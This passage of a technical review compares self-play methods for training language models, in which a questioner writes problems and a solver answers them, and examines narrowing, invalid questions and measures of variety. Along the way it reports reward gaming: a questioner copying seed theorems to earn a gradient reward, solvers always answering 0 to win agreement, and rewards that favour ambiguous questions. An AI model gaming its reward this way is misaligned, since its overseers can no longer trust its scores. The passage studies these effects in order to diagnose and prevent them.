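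Chen and colleagues report that their questioner stays varied without a repetition penalty. On arithmetic, they compared problems the questioner wrote one at a time during training with 6,400 that the model wrote before training. The model wrote those 16 per response, from a prompt that asked for a range from easy to hard. In a plot made with principal component analysis, which reduces data to the few directions in which it varies most, the problems written during training were much more spread out. The solver also learned more from them. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can do little with an instruction to be diverse, whereas the solver's answers give it a measurable target that keeps changing.

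This makes sense for arithmetic, where a harder problem often needs new operations, such as powers and brackets. In other subjects, a questioner can make an exercise harder by adding conditions to a familiar template.

The comparison also changes two things at once, the training and the number of problems per response. A model that writes 16 problems in a row may fall into a pattern that it would avoid if it wrote them separately. A questioner that writes one problem at a time but never trains would be a better control. Chen and colleagues did run this version, but they report only the solver's accuracy:

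| | Multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver before training | 79.1% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| Questioner never updated | 93.4% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
| Questioner updated every five steps | 94.8% | 60.0% | 39.1% |

When the questioner wasn't updated, the solver still made about nine tenths of the gain on multiplication and three quarters on linear equations. Training the questioner mattered more for programming, but the results don't show whether variety was the reason. The control is also imperfect because both roles share weights, so training the solver probably changed the questions too.

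In their study of the Absolute Zero Reasoner, Chae and colleagues also found that entropy stayed higher for writing tasks than for solving them throughout training. When they gave 800 questions from different stages of training to the same two models, the later questions were harder and drew longer answers. But difficulty doesn't always rise, since the single-model baseline that Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained on similar tasks drifted towards simpler programs.

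The entropy gap between the roles is weak evidence against narrowing. There are many programs to write but only one correct output for each, so the questioner would probably have higher entropy even before training. The model's overall entropy stayed higher when the questioner stopped learning, which is better evidence. Chae and colleagues think this is because updates for two roles put twice as much pressure on the same weights. If so, training the questioner reduces randomness. They also tried a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, but it barely affected entropy and lowered validation accuracy by 2%.

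### When concentration is the right response

Another defence is that the questioner is right to concentrate on the kinds of facts the summary gets wrong. If a summary gets its dates wrong and its causal claims right, questions about dates expose the errors. Training then corrects them, and the reward for asking about dates falls. If the questioner covered all question types equally, many of its questions would be about facts the summary already states correctly.

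This argument works for errors the summary writer can correct, but less well for omissions that a one-page summary has no room to fix.

It also fails when the same questions set the artifact's whole score. Suppose that two summaries each state six dates and figures and four causes, and the questioner asks only about the dates and figures:

| | Dates and figures correct | Causes correct | Score from the questioner | Share of all ten facts correct |
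|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 100% | 60% |
| Summary B | 5 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 83% | 90% |

The questions work well as a search for errors in Summary B, because they find its one mistake. However, using them as a reward trains the writer to produce summaries like A. The questioner might start asking about causes later, but by then the writer will have learned to neglect them, and it may neglect dates next.

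A designer can use the questioner to search for errors and a fixed mix of questions to score the summary. Reweighting the questioner's results instead takes less work. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of the questions and the designer wants it to have weight wᵢ, each result of that type counts wᵢ/pᵢ times. With 95 date questions, 5 cause questions and equal weights, each date question counts about 0.53 times and each cause question 10 times.

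Half of the score then depends on five questions. If the summary can answer 80% of all possible cause questions, the standard error for that half is about 18 percentage points. If the questioner never asks about causes, reweighting by type can't make up for the missing questions. It also doesn't correct for a questioner that picks the hardest dates to ask about.

### The damage from invalid questions

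A question can be new but useless because it has no answer or has several. Li, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of R-Zero's first five rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether each was valid, meaning clear, solvable and possible to grade. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed R-Zero's filter on solver agreement, the share was 27.64%. An invalid question in that round was therefore about 1.7 times as likely to pass the filter as a valid one.

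The researchers also sorted 1,317 invalid questions from the solver's training data by their main flaw. About 29% contained a contradiction, 27% had no solution, 24% were ambiguous and 14% lacked necessary information.

The uncertainty reward favours ambiguous questions more as the solver improves. Suppose the solver reaches the right answer with probability c and its wrong answers all differ. On a valid question, the largest group of matching answers will contain about a fraction c of the answers. If a question has two equally natural readings, and the solver gets each reading right with the same probability c, the largest group will contain about c/2.

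| Solver's accuracy c | Reward for a valid question | Reward for an ambiguous question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Once c passes two thirds, the ambiguous question gets a higher reward than the valid one. With a perfect solver, the valid question gets no reward and the ambiguous one gets the highest possible reward. The filter has the same weakness, because it removes questions with widely scattered answers but keeps the kind of split that two clear readings produce. Contradictory questions can have a similar effect, because the answer depends on which condition the solver ignores.

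#### Repairing the questions

To test whether invalid questions harm the solver, Li, Huang and colleagues trained the same base model on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original set, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the second, keeping the subject and changing the difficulty as little as possible. The two solvers did about equally well at first and then diverged. The untrained model averaged 46.17 on seven mathematics benchmarks. By the end of training, the solver trained on the original set averaged only 46.54, while the one trained on the repaired set averaged 49.91.

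This is the most direct evidence that validity matters, but it doesn't show how. The repaired set has 507 more usable questions, so some of the improvement could come from extra practice rather than from removing the harm done by invalid questions. Training a third solver on only the 766 valid questions would separate the two effects. A much stronger model also rewrote two fifths of the set, and it may have improved those questions in ways other than fixing their flaws.

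#### Teaching the solver to reject

Li, Huang and colleagues propose R-Quest, which uses the solver to detect invalid questions. Before self-play, the solver trains on 1,943 labelled questions from R-Zero, 59% of them invalid. It must either answer each question or return "INVALID". A correct answer or a correct rejection scores 1, rejecting a valid question scores −0.5, and any other wrong response scores 0.

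The deduction discourages the solver from rejecting every question, which would score an average of 0.59 without the deduction and 0.38 with it. But a solver that cannot answer a question still does best to reject it unless the question is more than two-thirds likely to be valid. The check may therefore penalize difficult questions too heavily.

During self-play, the solver examines each new question nine times. If more than half of the responses reject the question, the questioner's reward is ½ − u, where u is the share that reject it. A question rejected seven times out of nine therefore earns −0.28. Questions that pass go on to the novelty check and can earn the usual uncertainty reward. The same validity check filters the solver's training data. A tenth of that data comes from the original labelled set so that the solver keeps its ability to reject.

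The share of valid questions rose from 88.0% in the first round to between 94.5% and 97.5% in rounds four to ten. By round ten, the solver rejected 86.4% of the invalid questions in a held-out set. However, its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, was only 72.9%, so it must have accepted only about 59% of the valid ones. That test used one response per question, and the vote among nine may do better. But if the wrongly rejected questions tend to be unusual, the check could push the questioner towards familiar types.

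Li, Huang and colleagues then removed each kind of feedback. The scores below are the best averages from five rounds. The last column describes mathematics scores over ten rounds.

| Feedback to the questioner | Mathematics | Code | General reasoning | Over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity and novelty | 51.64 | 62.69 | 32.75 | best score in round ten |
| Validity only | 51.02 | 61.98 | 31.80 | mild decline, still above the untrained model |
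| Novelty only | 50.27 | 61.28 | 31.53 | late collapse |
| Neither (R-Zero) | 49.10 | 59.27 | 31.21 | falls to 34.60 |

The gaps after five rounds are small, and the researchers give no error ranges. The longer runs separate the versions more clearly and support the view that validity matters more than novelty. But a validity check has to keep learning. With novelty feedback and a validity judge with fixed weights, the mathematics score was 49.93, slightly below the score without validity feedback.

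#### Bad questions or bad labels?

Experiments with programs also support the case for checking questions. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short Python programs and predict their output. A gate admitted a program to the training data only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate, accuracy rose from about 14% to 67–71% under every combination of rewards they tried. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every combination, even when the solver's reward depended on the true output. Letting 5% of the failed programs through the gate was enough to distort training. The gap between how often the solver's answers agreed and how often they were right grew from 0.16 to 0.44.

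But invalid questions don't explain every failure. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a toy programming language where a program's output is never ambiguous. Without the gate, solvers graded against the true output stayed close to their starting accuracy of 53%. Solvers rewarded for agreeing with their own other answers fell to 38% or 18%, depending on the questioner's reward. The fall to 18% came with a questioner graded against its own claimed answers, although in the Python experiment a questioner graded against the true output led to a faster collapse. Pu and colleagues think clean, well-structured tasks make it easier for the solver to settle on a shared wrong answer.

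*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar collapse without a questioner. Solvers trained to match their own majority answer collapsed on two fixed sets of mathematics problems. In one example, the solver reasoned correctly and then gave 0 as its final answer, because always answering 0 guarantees agreement.

R-Zero's labels were also very inaccurate. In round ten, the majority answer to its valid questions was right only 2.06% of the time, compared with 54.69% for R-Quest, so the solver was learning wrong answers even from valid questions. Invalid questions may have started this decline in label accuracy, but the agreement reward can cause it on its own.

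Invalidity and narrowing also overlap. A questioner can easily collapse onto a flawed template that reliably splits the solver's answers, and changing the template's constants may leave the flaw in place. For example, one of the polynomial questions from Mishra's largest cluster had no solution. Li, Huang and colleagues measured validity and question type separately, so it is unclear how many of R-Zero's repeated questions were also invalid. A validity check might reduce narrowing just by removing flawed templates.

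Even a perfect validity check leaves two problems. Pu and colleagues found that runs with a strict gate still reached a ceiling, which they attribute to the model's limited capacity to write new problems. A questioner that tests summaries could also collapse onto valid questions. A set of 60 questions about dates and figures, such as "In what year did the factory close?", would pass the check if each had one clear answer in the source document.

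### Rewarding what a question teaches

A designer could also reward each question for how much it helps the solver. Supporters of this approach can argue that variety then needs no separate reward, because more questions of a type the solver has mastered teach it nothing and should earn less. If one type stays useful for a long time, the questioner should keep producing it.

The result depends on how the designer measures usefulness. Wolf and colleagues counted a task as useful if a fixed solver succeeded in one to three of eight attempts. Training the questioner on a classifier's prediction of usefulness raised the share of useful programming tasks from 10.1% to 20.0%. The share of tasks on the most common topic, sorting order, rose from 32% to about 74%. Rewarding the lower of two classifiers' scores reduced that concentration only to 69%, and the share of useful tasks fell to 17.3%. In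 mathematics with a larger solver, the most common topic's share fell from 61% to 52%, so the approach doesn't always narrow the questions. But the solver never trained on the tasks, so it could not master sorting, which would have made those tasks less useful.

*CompassPlay* (2026) uses a more direct measure of what a task teaches. A gradient gives the direction in which changing a model's weights would alter its loss, a measure of error, fastest. If g is the gradient of the solver's loss on a new task and g_ref is the gradient on a set of reference problems, a small training step of size η on the new task lowers the reference loss by about

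η (g · g_ref).

The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so their lengths don't affect it. A task can receive the reward only if the solver gets it right in some attempts and wrong in others. Calculating the reward requires no trial training of the solver.

In one experiment, the model wrote and solved programming tasks, and the reference set was 32 competition mathematics problems that the questioner never saw. Replacing a reward for difficulty alone with the gradient reward raised average accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% on coding and from 47.7% to 50.4% on mathematics. These figures are averages of three runs. The mathematics gain is about the size of the variation between runs, so it is less certain than the coding gain.

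#### Copies of the seed

The second experiment used Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The questioner received a seed theorem that the solver had already proved and had to write a related one. The seed's proof supplied the reference gradient. The easiest way to match that gradient was to repeat the seed, and the questioner learned to do so. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems had a Jaccard token overlap above 0.8 with the seed. An audit at iteration 39 found that 77.5% were the same theorem with different names. Under a reward for difficulty, the copying rate fell below 1%.

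The researchers then multiplied the gradient reward by 1 − J, where J is the token overlap with the seed. An exact copy now earned nothing. Copying stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to the end of the run at iteration 150. They also tested each factor alone:

| Reward | Copies at iteration 115 | Theorems proved, compared with the difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient match only | 71.2% | +3.1 |
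| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Both | 0% | +13.6 |

The last column averages iterations 15 to 115 from one run of each version, with 3,323 target theorems. The differences are small, but they suggest that novelty is a poor goal by itself and is useful for correcting a reward for usefulness.

This weakens the case for leaving variety alone. Like the uncertainty reward, the gradient reward scores each task separately, so it doesn't fall as a batch fills with copies. It also ignores the gradients' lengths, which may make this worse, because a gradient usually shrinks as the solver masters a task but its direction may not change. In this system, copies are certain to lose their reward only when the solver gets them right every time.

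A reward could instead measure what a whole set of tasks teaches. *CompassPlay* also tests SOAR, an earlier method that trains a copy of the solver on a group of problems and rewards the group for the resulting improvement. A group of near-identical problems should earn less than a varied one. But all 64 problems in a group get the same reward, so the reward doesn't single out the redundant ones. SOAR also uses much more compute, taking 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps, compared with 95 for 200 steps of the gradient method. The SOAR test was a single run of a reimplementation that differed from the original in several ways.

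Kwan and colleagues provide further evidence against relying on usefulness alone. When they removed OpenSIR's rewards for variety, its average mathematics score fell from 29.57 to 26.84.

Supporters can reply that copying was a flaw in the Lean design. The programming version hid the reference problems from the questioner, used no novelty factor and still improved the solver. But its results concern accuracy and don't show how varied the tasks were. The choice of reference problems also acts as a soft quota. If 30 of the 32 problems were about algebra, the average gradient would mostly favour tasks that help with algebra. A designer using this method for summaries would need reference questions that represent what readers want to know, and would have to hide them from the questioner.

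## Whether more varied questions produce better results

In published experiments, some solvers improved as their questions became more varied, some got worse, and a few improved although their questions had hardly changed. These results only partly support the expectation, shared by most supporters of the remedies, that more varied questions improve a solver. The different measures of variety also give conflicting results.

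### Four measures of variety

Dineen and colleagues used four measures in their study of masking, including Self-BLEU and the novelty rate. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of each question against the others in the set, so a lower value means less shared wording. The novelty rate is the share of questions with a cosine distance above 0.3 from every question in earlier rounds.

The Vendi score starts from the matrix of cosine similarities between all pairs of questions. The eigenvalues of this matrix, divided by their sum, give shares λᵢ that add up to 1, and the score is

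exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ).

Suppose that 100 questions fall into five types, with identical embeddings within a type and a similarity of zero between types. The nonzero λᵢ are then the shares of the types. The Vendi score is 5 if each type has 20 questions, and about 1.25 if one type has 96 and the others have one each. In real embeddings, two questions that both ask for a year can lie far apart if one is about a factory and the other about a war, so a score of 42 doesn't mean that a questioner writes 42 types of question.

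Epiplexity measures how much structure a model with limited size and computing time can learn from a text. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* defines it through the model P, within those limits, that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the model's description, and the second term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data X with that model. Epiplexity is |P| for the model that minimizes the total. To estimate it, Dineen and colleagues fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the questions. They record the loss on each batch before the model trains on it, then subtract the loss on the same questions after training. If the recorded loss averages 1.5 bits per token and the loss after training is 1.1, the epiplexity is 0.4 bits per token. Epiplexity is low for copies of a single question, which the model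 learns almost at once, and for random strings, which it never learns to predict.

### Where the measures disagree

In ordinary R-Zero training, the Vendi score, epiplexity and the questioner's entropy all settled by the second round, while self-BLEU and the novelty rate stayed flat throughout. Dineen and colleagues conclude that surface measures don't detect the collapse. But the novelty rate isn't a surface measure, because it uses the same embeddings as the Vendi score. The first round also has no earlier round to be compared with, so the novelty rate could not have shown a change between rounds one and two, when most of the variety disappeared.

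The table shows how the 25% mask affected four measures for which the paper gives figures at both model sizes. All four improved, as did several others, but by very different amounts. Logical diversity is measured with a model trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another.

| Measure | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine distance between questions | +4.1% | +6.1% |
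| Distinct tokens used | +36% | +52% |
| Vendi score, rounds 1–5 pooled | +35% | +36% |
| Logical diversity | +68.1% | +19.4% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because the measures have different scales. The larger model gained more in cosine distance and distinct tokens, but the smaller model clearly gained more in logical diversity. A ranking of remedies by variety could therefore change with the measure.

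A further complication is that epiplexity depends on the model that does the learning. In experiments with programming tasks, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* found that epiplexity first rose and then fell as that model got larger. The paper suggests that a large enough model memorises the tasks instead of learning their structure. Epiplexity was also unstable in that paper's self-play runs, whereas it settled early in the R-Zero runs. The paper acknowledges that the measure is new and not widely validated, and that some of the structure it detects may be of no use to a solver.

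Some measures of variety also overlap with the reward. Mishra measured Prism's coverage in the same embedding space that Prism's reward uses. Li, He and colleagues measured R-Diverse's repetition and spread within each round using the same program embeddings as its penalties. Solver accuracy on outside benchmarks avoids this problem, since no questioner in these studies was rewarded for it.

### Accuracy results side by side

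The table below shows the main comparisons. All the methods use Qwen3 base models and are compared with R-Zero, except PopuLoRA, which uses Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and is compared with a single adapter that writes and solves its own problems.

| Tested by | Model | Method | Score | Comparison | Rounds | Basis of the score | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, He and colleagues | 4B | R-Diverse | 50.68 | 49.07 | 3 | single figure | last |
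| Li, He and colleagues | 4B | R-Diverse | 52.59 | 49.07 | 5 (R-Zero 3) | single figure | last |
| Li, He and colleagues | 8B | R-Diverse | 56.46 | 54.69 | 5 (R-Zero 3) | single figure | last |
| Li, Huang and colleagues | 4B | R-Diverse | 49.82 | 49.10 | 5 | single figure | best on the tests |
| Li, Huang and colleagues | 4B | OCNR | 49.57 | 49.10 | 5 | single figure | best on the tests |
| Li, Huang and colleagues | 4B | R-Quest | 51.64 | 49.10 | 5 | single figure | best on the tests |
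| Mishra | 4B | Prism, MATH-500 only | 81.02 | 79.60 | 4 | single figure | last |
| Dineen and colleagues | 4B | 15% mask | 39.3 | 38.3 | 5 | mean of 3 runs | last |
| Dineen and colleagues | 4B | 25% mask | 36.5 | 38.3 | 5 | mean of 3 runs | last |
| Dineen and colleagues | 8B | 25% mask | 43.8 | 39.4 | 5 | mean of 3 runs | last |
| Dineen and colleagues | 8B | KL-Cov | 41.6 | 39.4 | 5 | mean of 3 runs | last |
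| Dineen and colleagues | 8B | Clip-Cov | 41.5 | 39.4 | 5 | mean of 3 runs | last |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | 7B | PopuLoRA, mathematics | 38.2 | 34.1 | 200 steps | mean of 8 adapters | last |

Scores from different studies can't be ranked against each other. The untrained four-billion-parameter model scores 88.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, in the R-Quest paper, 87.8% in the R-Diverse paper, 72.6% in the Prism paper and 63.5% in the masking study. The model is the same each time, so the 25-point spread must come from differences in prompts, sampling and marking. This spread is much larger than any method's lead in the table.

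### R-Diverse's shrinking lead

In its own paper, R-Diverse beats R-Zero by 3.52 points, but this compares R-Diverse after five rounds with R-Zero after three. The lead is 1.61 points after three rounds each and nearly 10 after five each, because R-Zero's score had fallen to 42.9 by then. The 3.52-point lead compares each method at its best round, which is reasonable if someone can tell which round is best.

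When Li, Huang and colleagues reran both methods and also took each one's best round, R-Diverse led R-Zero by only 0.72 points. R-Zero scored almost the same as before, so the lead shrank almost entirely because R-Diverse scored 2.77 points lower. More than half of that drop came from two small competition sets, AMC and AIME 2024.

The rerun could have underestimated R-Diverse, because a rival team built the method from its published description and had less reason to tune it than its inventors did. The original paper may also have overestimated the lead, because it probably compared its own run of R-Diverse with scores copied from the R-Zero paper. Its averages for R-Zero and the untrained model match that paper's figures to two decimals. The two studies also mark answers differently. The untrained model averages 46.17 in the rerun and 42.58 in the original, and Minerva, a benchmark of university-level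 problems, accounts for over half of that gap.

Choosing each method's best round by its test benchmark scores also inflates the reported results. If five rounds are equally good and each score has random noise with standard deviation σ, the highest of the five scores will be about 1.16σ too high on average. For a method with only two rounds near its peak, the inflation is 0.56σ. This slightly favours methods that hold steady over methods that peak and decline.

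Results on a second model family support R-Diverse even less. OctoThinker-3B, which derives from Llama, scored 24.90 before training, 28.12 with OCNR, 28.25 with R-Zero, 28.61 with R-Diverse and 30.69 with R-Quest.

R-Quest's 2.54-point lead over R-Zero may also come partly from labelled data rather than more varied questions. Before self-play, its solver trains on labelled questions, including 802 valid ones with checked answers. This initial training alone raised the four-billion-parameter model's score from 46.17 to 47.07. The comparison doesn't include an R-Zero run with the same labelled questions, so it is unclear how much of the lead would remain.

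The ablations give a better estimate of what variety contributes. Once R-Quest had validity feedback, adding novelty feedback raised its best score by only 0.62 points. R-Diverse's ablations suggest that variety isn't responsible for all of its gain either. Removing the replay of old questions, which affects what the solver practises, lowered its score by 1.41 points.

### More variety, higher or lower accuracy

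The masking study comes closest to testing whether accuracy follows variety. The table sets the pooled Vendi scores from the runs by Dineen and colleagues beside the solver's accuracy:

| When the 25% mask applied | 4B: Vendi score | 4B: accuracy | 8B: Vendi score | 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.1 | 38.3 | 42.2 | 39.4 |
| Training only | 55.7 | 37.4 | 46.1 | 41.8 |
| Writing only | 64.3 | 37.8 | 55.5 | 42.2 |
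| Both | 70.2 | 36.5 | 57.2 | 43.8 |

With the larger model, accuracy rises at every step. With the smaller one, the most varied questions produced the worst solver.

If the individual benchmarks are treated as independent, the larger model's gain of 4.4 points has a standard error of about 1.7, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The smaller model lost 1.8 points with the 25% mask (standard error about 1.2) and gained 1.0 with the 15% mask (standard error about 0.7). Both changes could easily be noise, so the smaller model's results are better read as showing no clear benefit than as showing harm.

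The larger model's gain also depends on the weight of small benchmarks in the average. AMC, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 contain only 100 of the evaluation's 2,829 problems but account for over four fifths of the gain. If every problem counted equally, the gain would be about 2.2 points instead of 4.4.

The solver may have improved mainly because it had more questions of suitable difficulty, rather than because the questions were more varied. The mask nearly tripled the number of suitable questions with the larger model, but raised it only from 946 to 1,222 with the smaller one. Training both solvers on the same number of questions of the same difficulty would separate the two explanations.

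The entropy controls raise a similar doubt. KL-Cov and Clip-Cov barely changed the questions on the measures reported, but the larger solver still gained about two points. Perhaps these methods changed the questions in ways those measures don't detect, or perhaps the ordinary runs did unusually badly. The ordinary runs' average on AMC has a standard error of 7.7 points, and after five rounds their solver was only half a point better than the untrained model.

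#### The same questions with a fresh solver

Dineen and colleagues also tested the questions outside the loop. They kept the larger questioners' fifth-round questions whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a new four-billion-parameter model on each set. The model averaged 41.3 when trained on the masked questions, 39.4 on KL-Cov's, 38.2 on ordinary R-Zero's and 37.5 on Clip-Cov's. The untrained model averaged 30.1.

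This is useful evidence because incorrect answers can't explain the difference. It also suggests that a small solver can benefit from varied questions, and that the smaller model's problem was that it couldn't write good questions under a heavy mask. But the scores have no error ranges, and the largest lead on any benchmark, on AMC, is four problems out of 40. The sets may also have differed in size, in which case three passes over each would have given the model trained on the larger set more updates.

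The ordinary questions still raised the new model's score by about eight points. Narrow questions can evidently improve a solver considerably, at least when the questions' answers are correct.

#### Too much pressure towards variety

Mishra tested Prism's two changes separately on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| | Questioner continues from the previous questioner | Questioner starts from the latest solver |
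|---|---|---|
| No reward for rare topics | 79.60 | 79.12 |
| Reward for rare topics | 80.46 | 81.02 |

The topic reward adds 0.86 points in the first column and 1.90 in the second. Each problem is worth 0.2 points, so the total gain from 79.60 to 81.02 amounts to about seven more problems solved. A single score near 80% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.8 points, although comparing two solvers on the same problems removes some of that noise.

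Mishra reports rerunning R-Zero, but five of the seven benchmark scores given for R-Zero, including the 79.60, match those in the R-Diverse paper to two decimals. Separate training runs would hardly ever agree so closely, so the 79.60 probably comes from an earlier publication. The other three scores in the table can't come from a single pass over 500 problems, because they aren't multiples of 0.2. They may be averages over several passes, but the paper describes only greedy decoding, which normally gives one answer per problem.

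The score was 78.32 with a topic reward weight of 1, 79.80 at 3, 81.02 at 5 and 78.80 at 8. Mishra's explanation is that a weak reward can't change the questioner's existing tendencies, while a strong one makes it produce questions on obscure topics even when those questions are worse. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a weight of 1 did worse than no topic reward. Random variation between runs could produce much of this pattern.

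Li, Huang and colleagues saw a similar loss with R-Quest's stricter novelty check. This loss and the smaller model's results under the 25% mask make it unlikely that more variety is always better. Each method has a setting that controls how strongly it favors variety, and the designers reported their main results at the value that worked best.

#### What the population's gain measures

PopuLoRA's solvers improved at both programming and mathematics. Creus Castanyer and colleagues report that the solvers averaged 27.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, compared with 17.3% for the single adapter. The gains were under two points on two easier programming sets. Mathematics scores rose by 4.1 points, even though the adapters trained only on programming tasks.

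The comparison gives each adapter the same amount of computation, so the population, which trains eight adapters to the baseline's one, used several times as much in total. Longer training might not have helped the baseline much, since it was already solving nearly all of its own problems. But the population's gain can't be attributed to variety, because the system also made the problems harder and separated the questioner from the solver.

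### Ten rounds of training

Differences between methods grow as self-play continues. Li, Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero and R-Quest for ten rounds with the four-billion-parameter model. R-Zero peaked at 49.10 in round three and fell to 34.60 by round ten, 11.57 points below the untrained model. R-Quest reached its highest score, 51.92, in round ten, which was 5.75 points above the untrained model. R-Quest scored higher in every round than R-Zero did in its best round.

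The final gap of 17.32 points is a good measure of stability but exaggerates the practical advantage. Someone who stopped R-Zero after its third round would be only 2.82 points behind. But they would need reliable test questions to know when to stop, and self-play without outside answers is meant for cases where such questions are scarce.

Variety alone probably wouldn't have prevented this decline, since R-Quest also collapsed without its validity feedback. Li, Huang and colleagues don't report ten-round results for R-Diverse or OCNR, the two rival methods that target repetition. In its own paper, R-Diverse was still improving after five rounds.

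R-Zero also declines at different speeds in different set-ups. In the runs by Dineen and colleagues, the questions had narrowed by the second round, but after five rounds the smaller solver was still 8.2 points above the untrained model. This may be because their solver trained on the questioner's stated answers instead of the answers it gave most often itself. If so, narrowing doesn't by itself make a solver collapse within five rounds, and the source of the answers matters a good deal.

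### An experiment on summaries

These results do not measure how narrowing affects summaries, captions or notes. Narrow questions could harm a summariser more than a solver, because a solver can transfer what it learns to other subjects. R-Quest trained on mathematics alone and raised its average on programming benchmarks from 58.79 to 62.69. A summary of fixed length has no such transfer, because a sentence about a date leaves less room for a cause.

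A direct test would train two copies of the same summariser, each against a questioner that is rewarded whenever a reader of the summary fails to answer correctly. One questioner could ask any question. For the other, a program would choose the type of each question so that every type appears equally often. Both copies would have the same documents, length limit, number of questions and judge.

Two more summarisers would help to interpret the result. One would be trained on a fixed list of balanced questions, to show whether a changing questioner improves on a fixed list. The other would be trained against a questioner that is given balanced prompts but is not trained itself, to separate the effect of the question mix from the effect of the reward.

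The researchers would also have to sort a sample of each questioner's questions by type in every round, to check whether the free questioner had narrowed. If it hadn't, the experiment couldn't show what narrowing does.

#### Choosing the final test

All the summarisers would then summarise new documents and face held-out questions that neither questioner had written. The mix of these questions matters a great deal. In the earlier example, a report contains 60 dates and figures and 5 causes, and the summary has room for 10 facts. Suppose that training against the free questioner leads to a summary with only dates and figures, while training against the balanced one leads to an even split:

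| Summariser trained against | Dates and figures kept | Causes kept | Score if questions follow the report's mix | Score if half the questions ask about causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free questioner | 10 of 60 | 0 of 5 | 15% | 8% |
| Balanced questioner | 5 of 60 | 5 of 5 | 15% | 54% |

On a test that samples the report's facts evenly, these summaries get the same score, because any ten facts are worth the same. Their scores differ clearly on a test balanced by type, but that test also gives the second summariser an advantage, because its training questions had the same mix of types.

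Reporting the score for each question type separately would let readers apply their own weights. A more independent check would be to ask people who need the report to write down their questions before they see any summary. The researchers could then count how many of those questions each summary answers. They could also have people make a decision using only the summary and compare it with the decision they would make from the full report.

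The test should use a different judge from the one used in training, since a summariser can learn to write sentences that a particular judge accepts too easily. It should also let the reader reply "unanswerable", so that a lucky guess at a year doesn't count as evidence that the summary contains it.

The experiment would need to test each summariser on roughly 390 questions of each type, or nearly 2,000 questions across five types. That would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points on a given type, if about half of the answers are correct. Using the same questions for every summariser would reduce the number needed, but drawing many questions from each document would increase it. Each version should also be trained several times from different random seeds, so that one unusual run does not decide the result.

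If the summariser trained with narrow questions did as well on every question type as the one trained with balanced questions, narrowing would be mostly harmless for summaries, and designers could leave the questioner alone. If it did better on dates and figures but worse on everything else, the narrow questions would have changed which facts it keeps without making it worse at summarising, and the value of balance would depend on what readers need. If it also did worse on dates and figures in new documents, it would probably have learned to exploit patterns in the questions rather than to keep the right facts.
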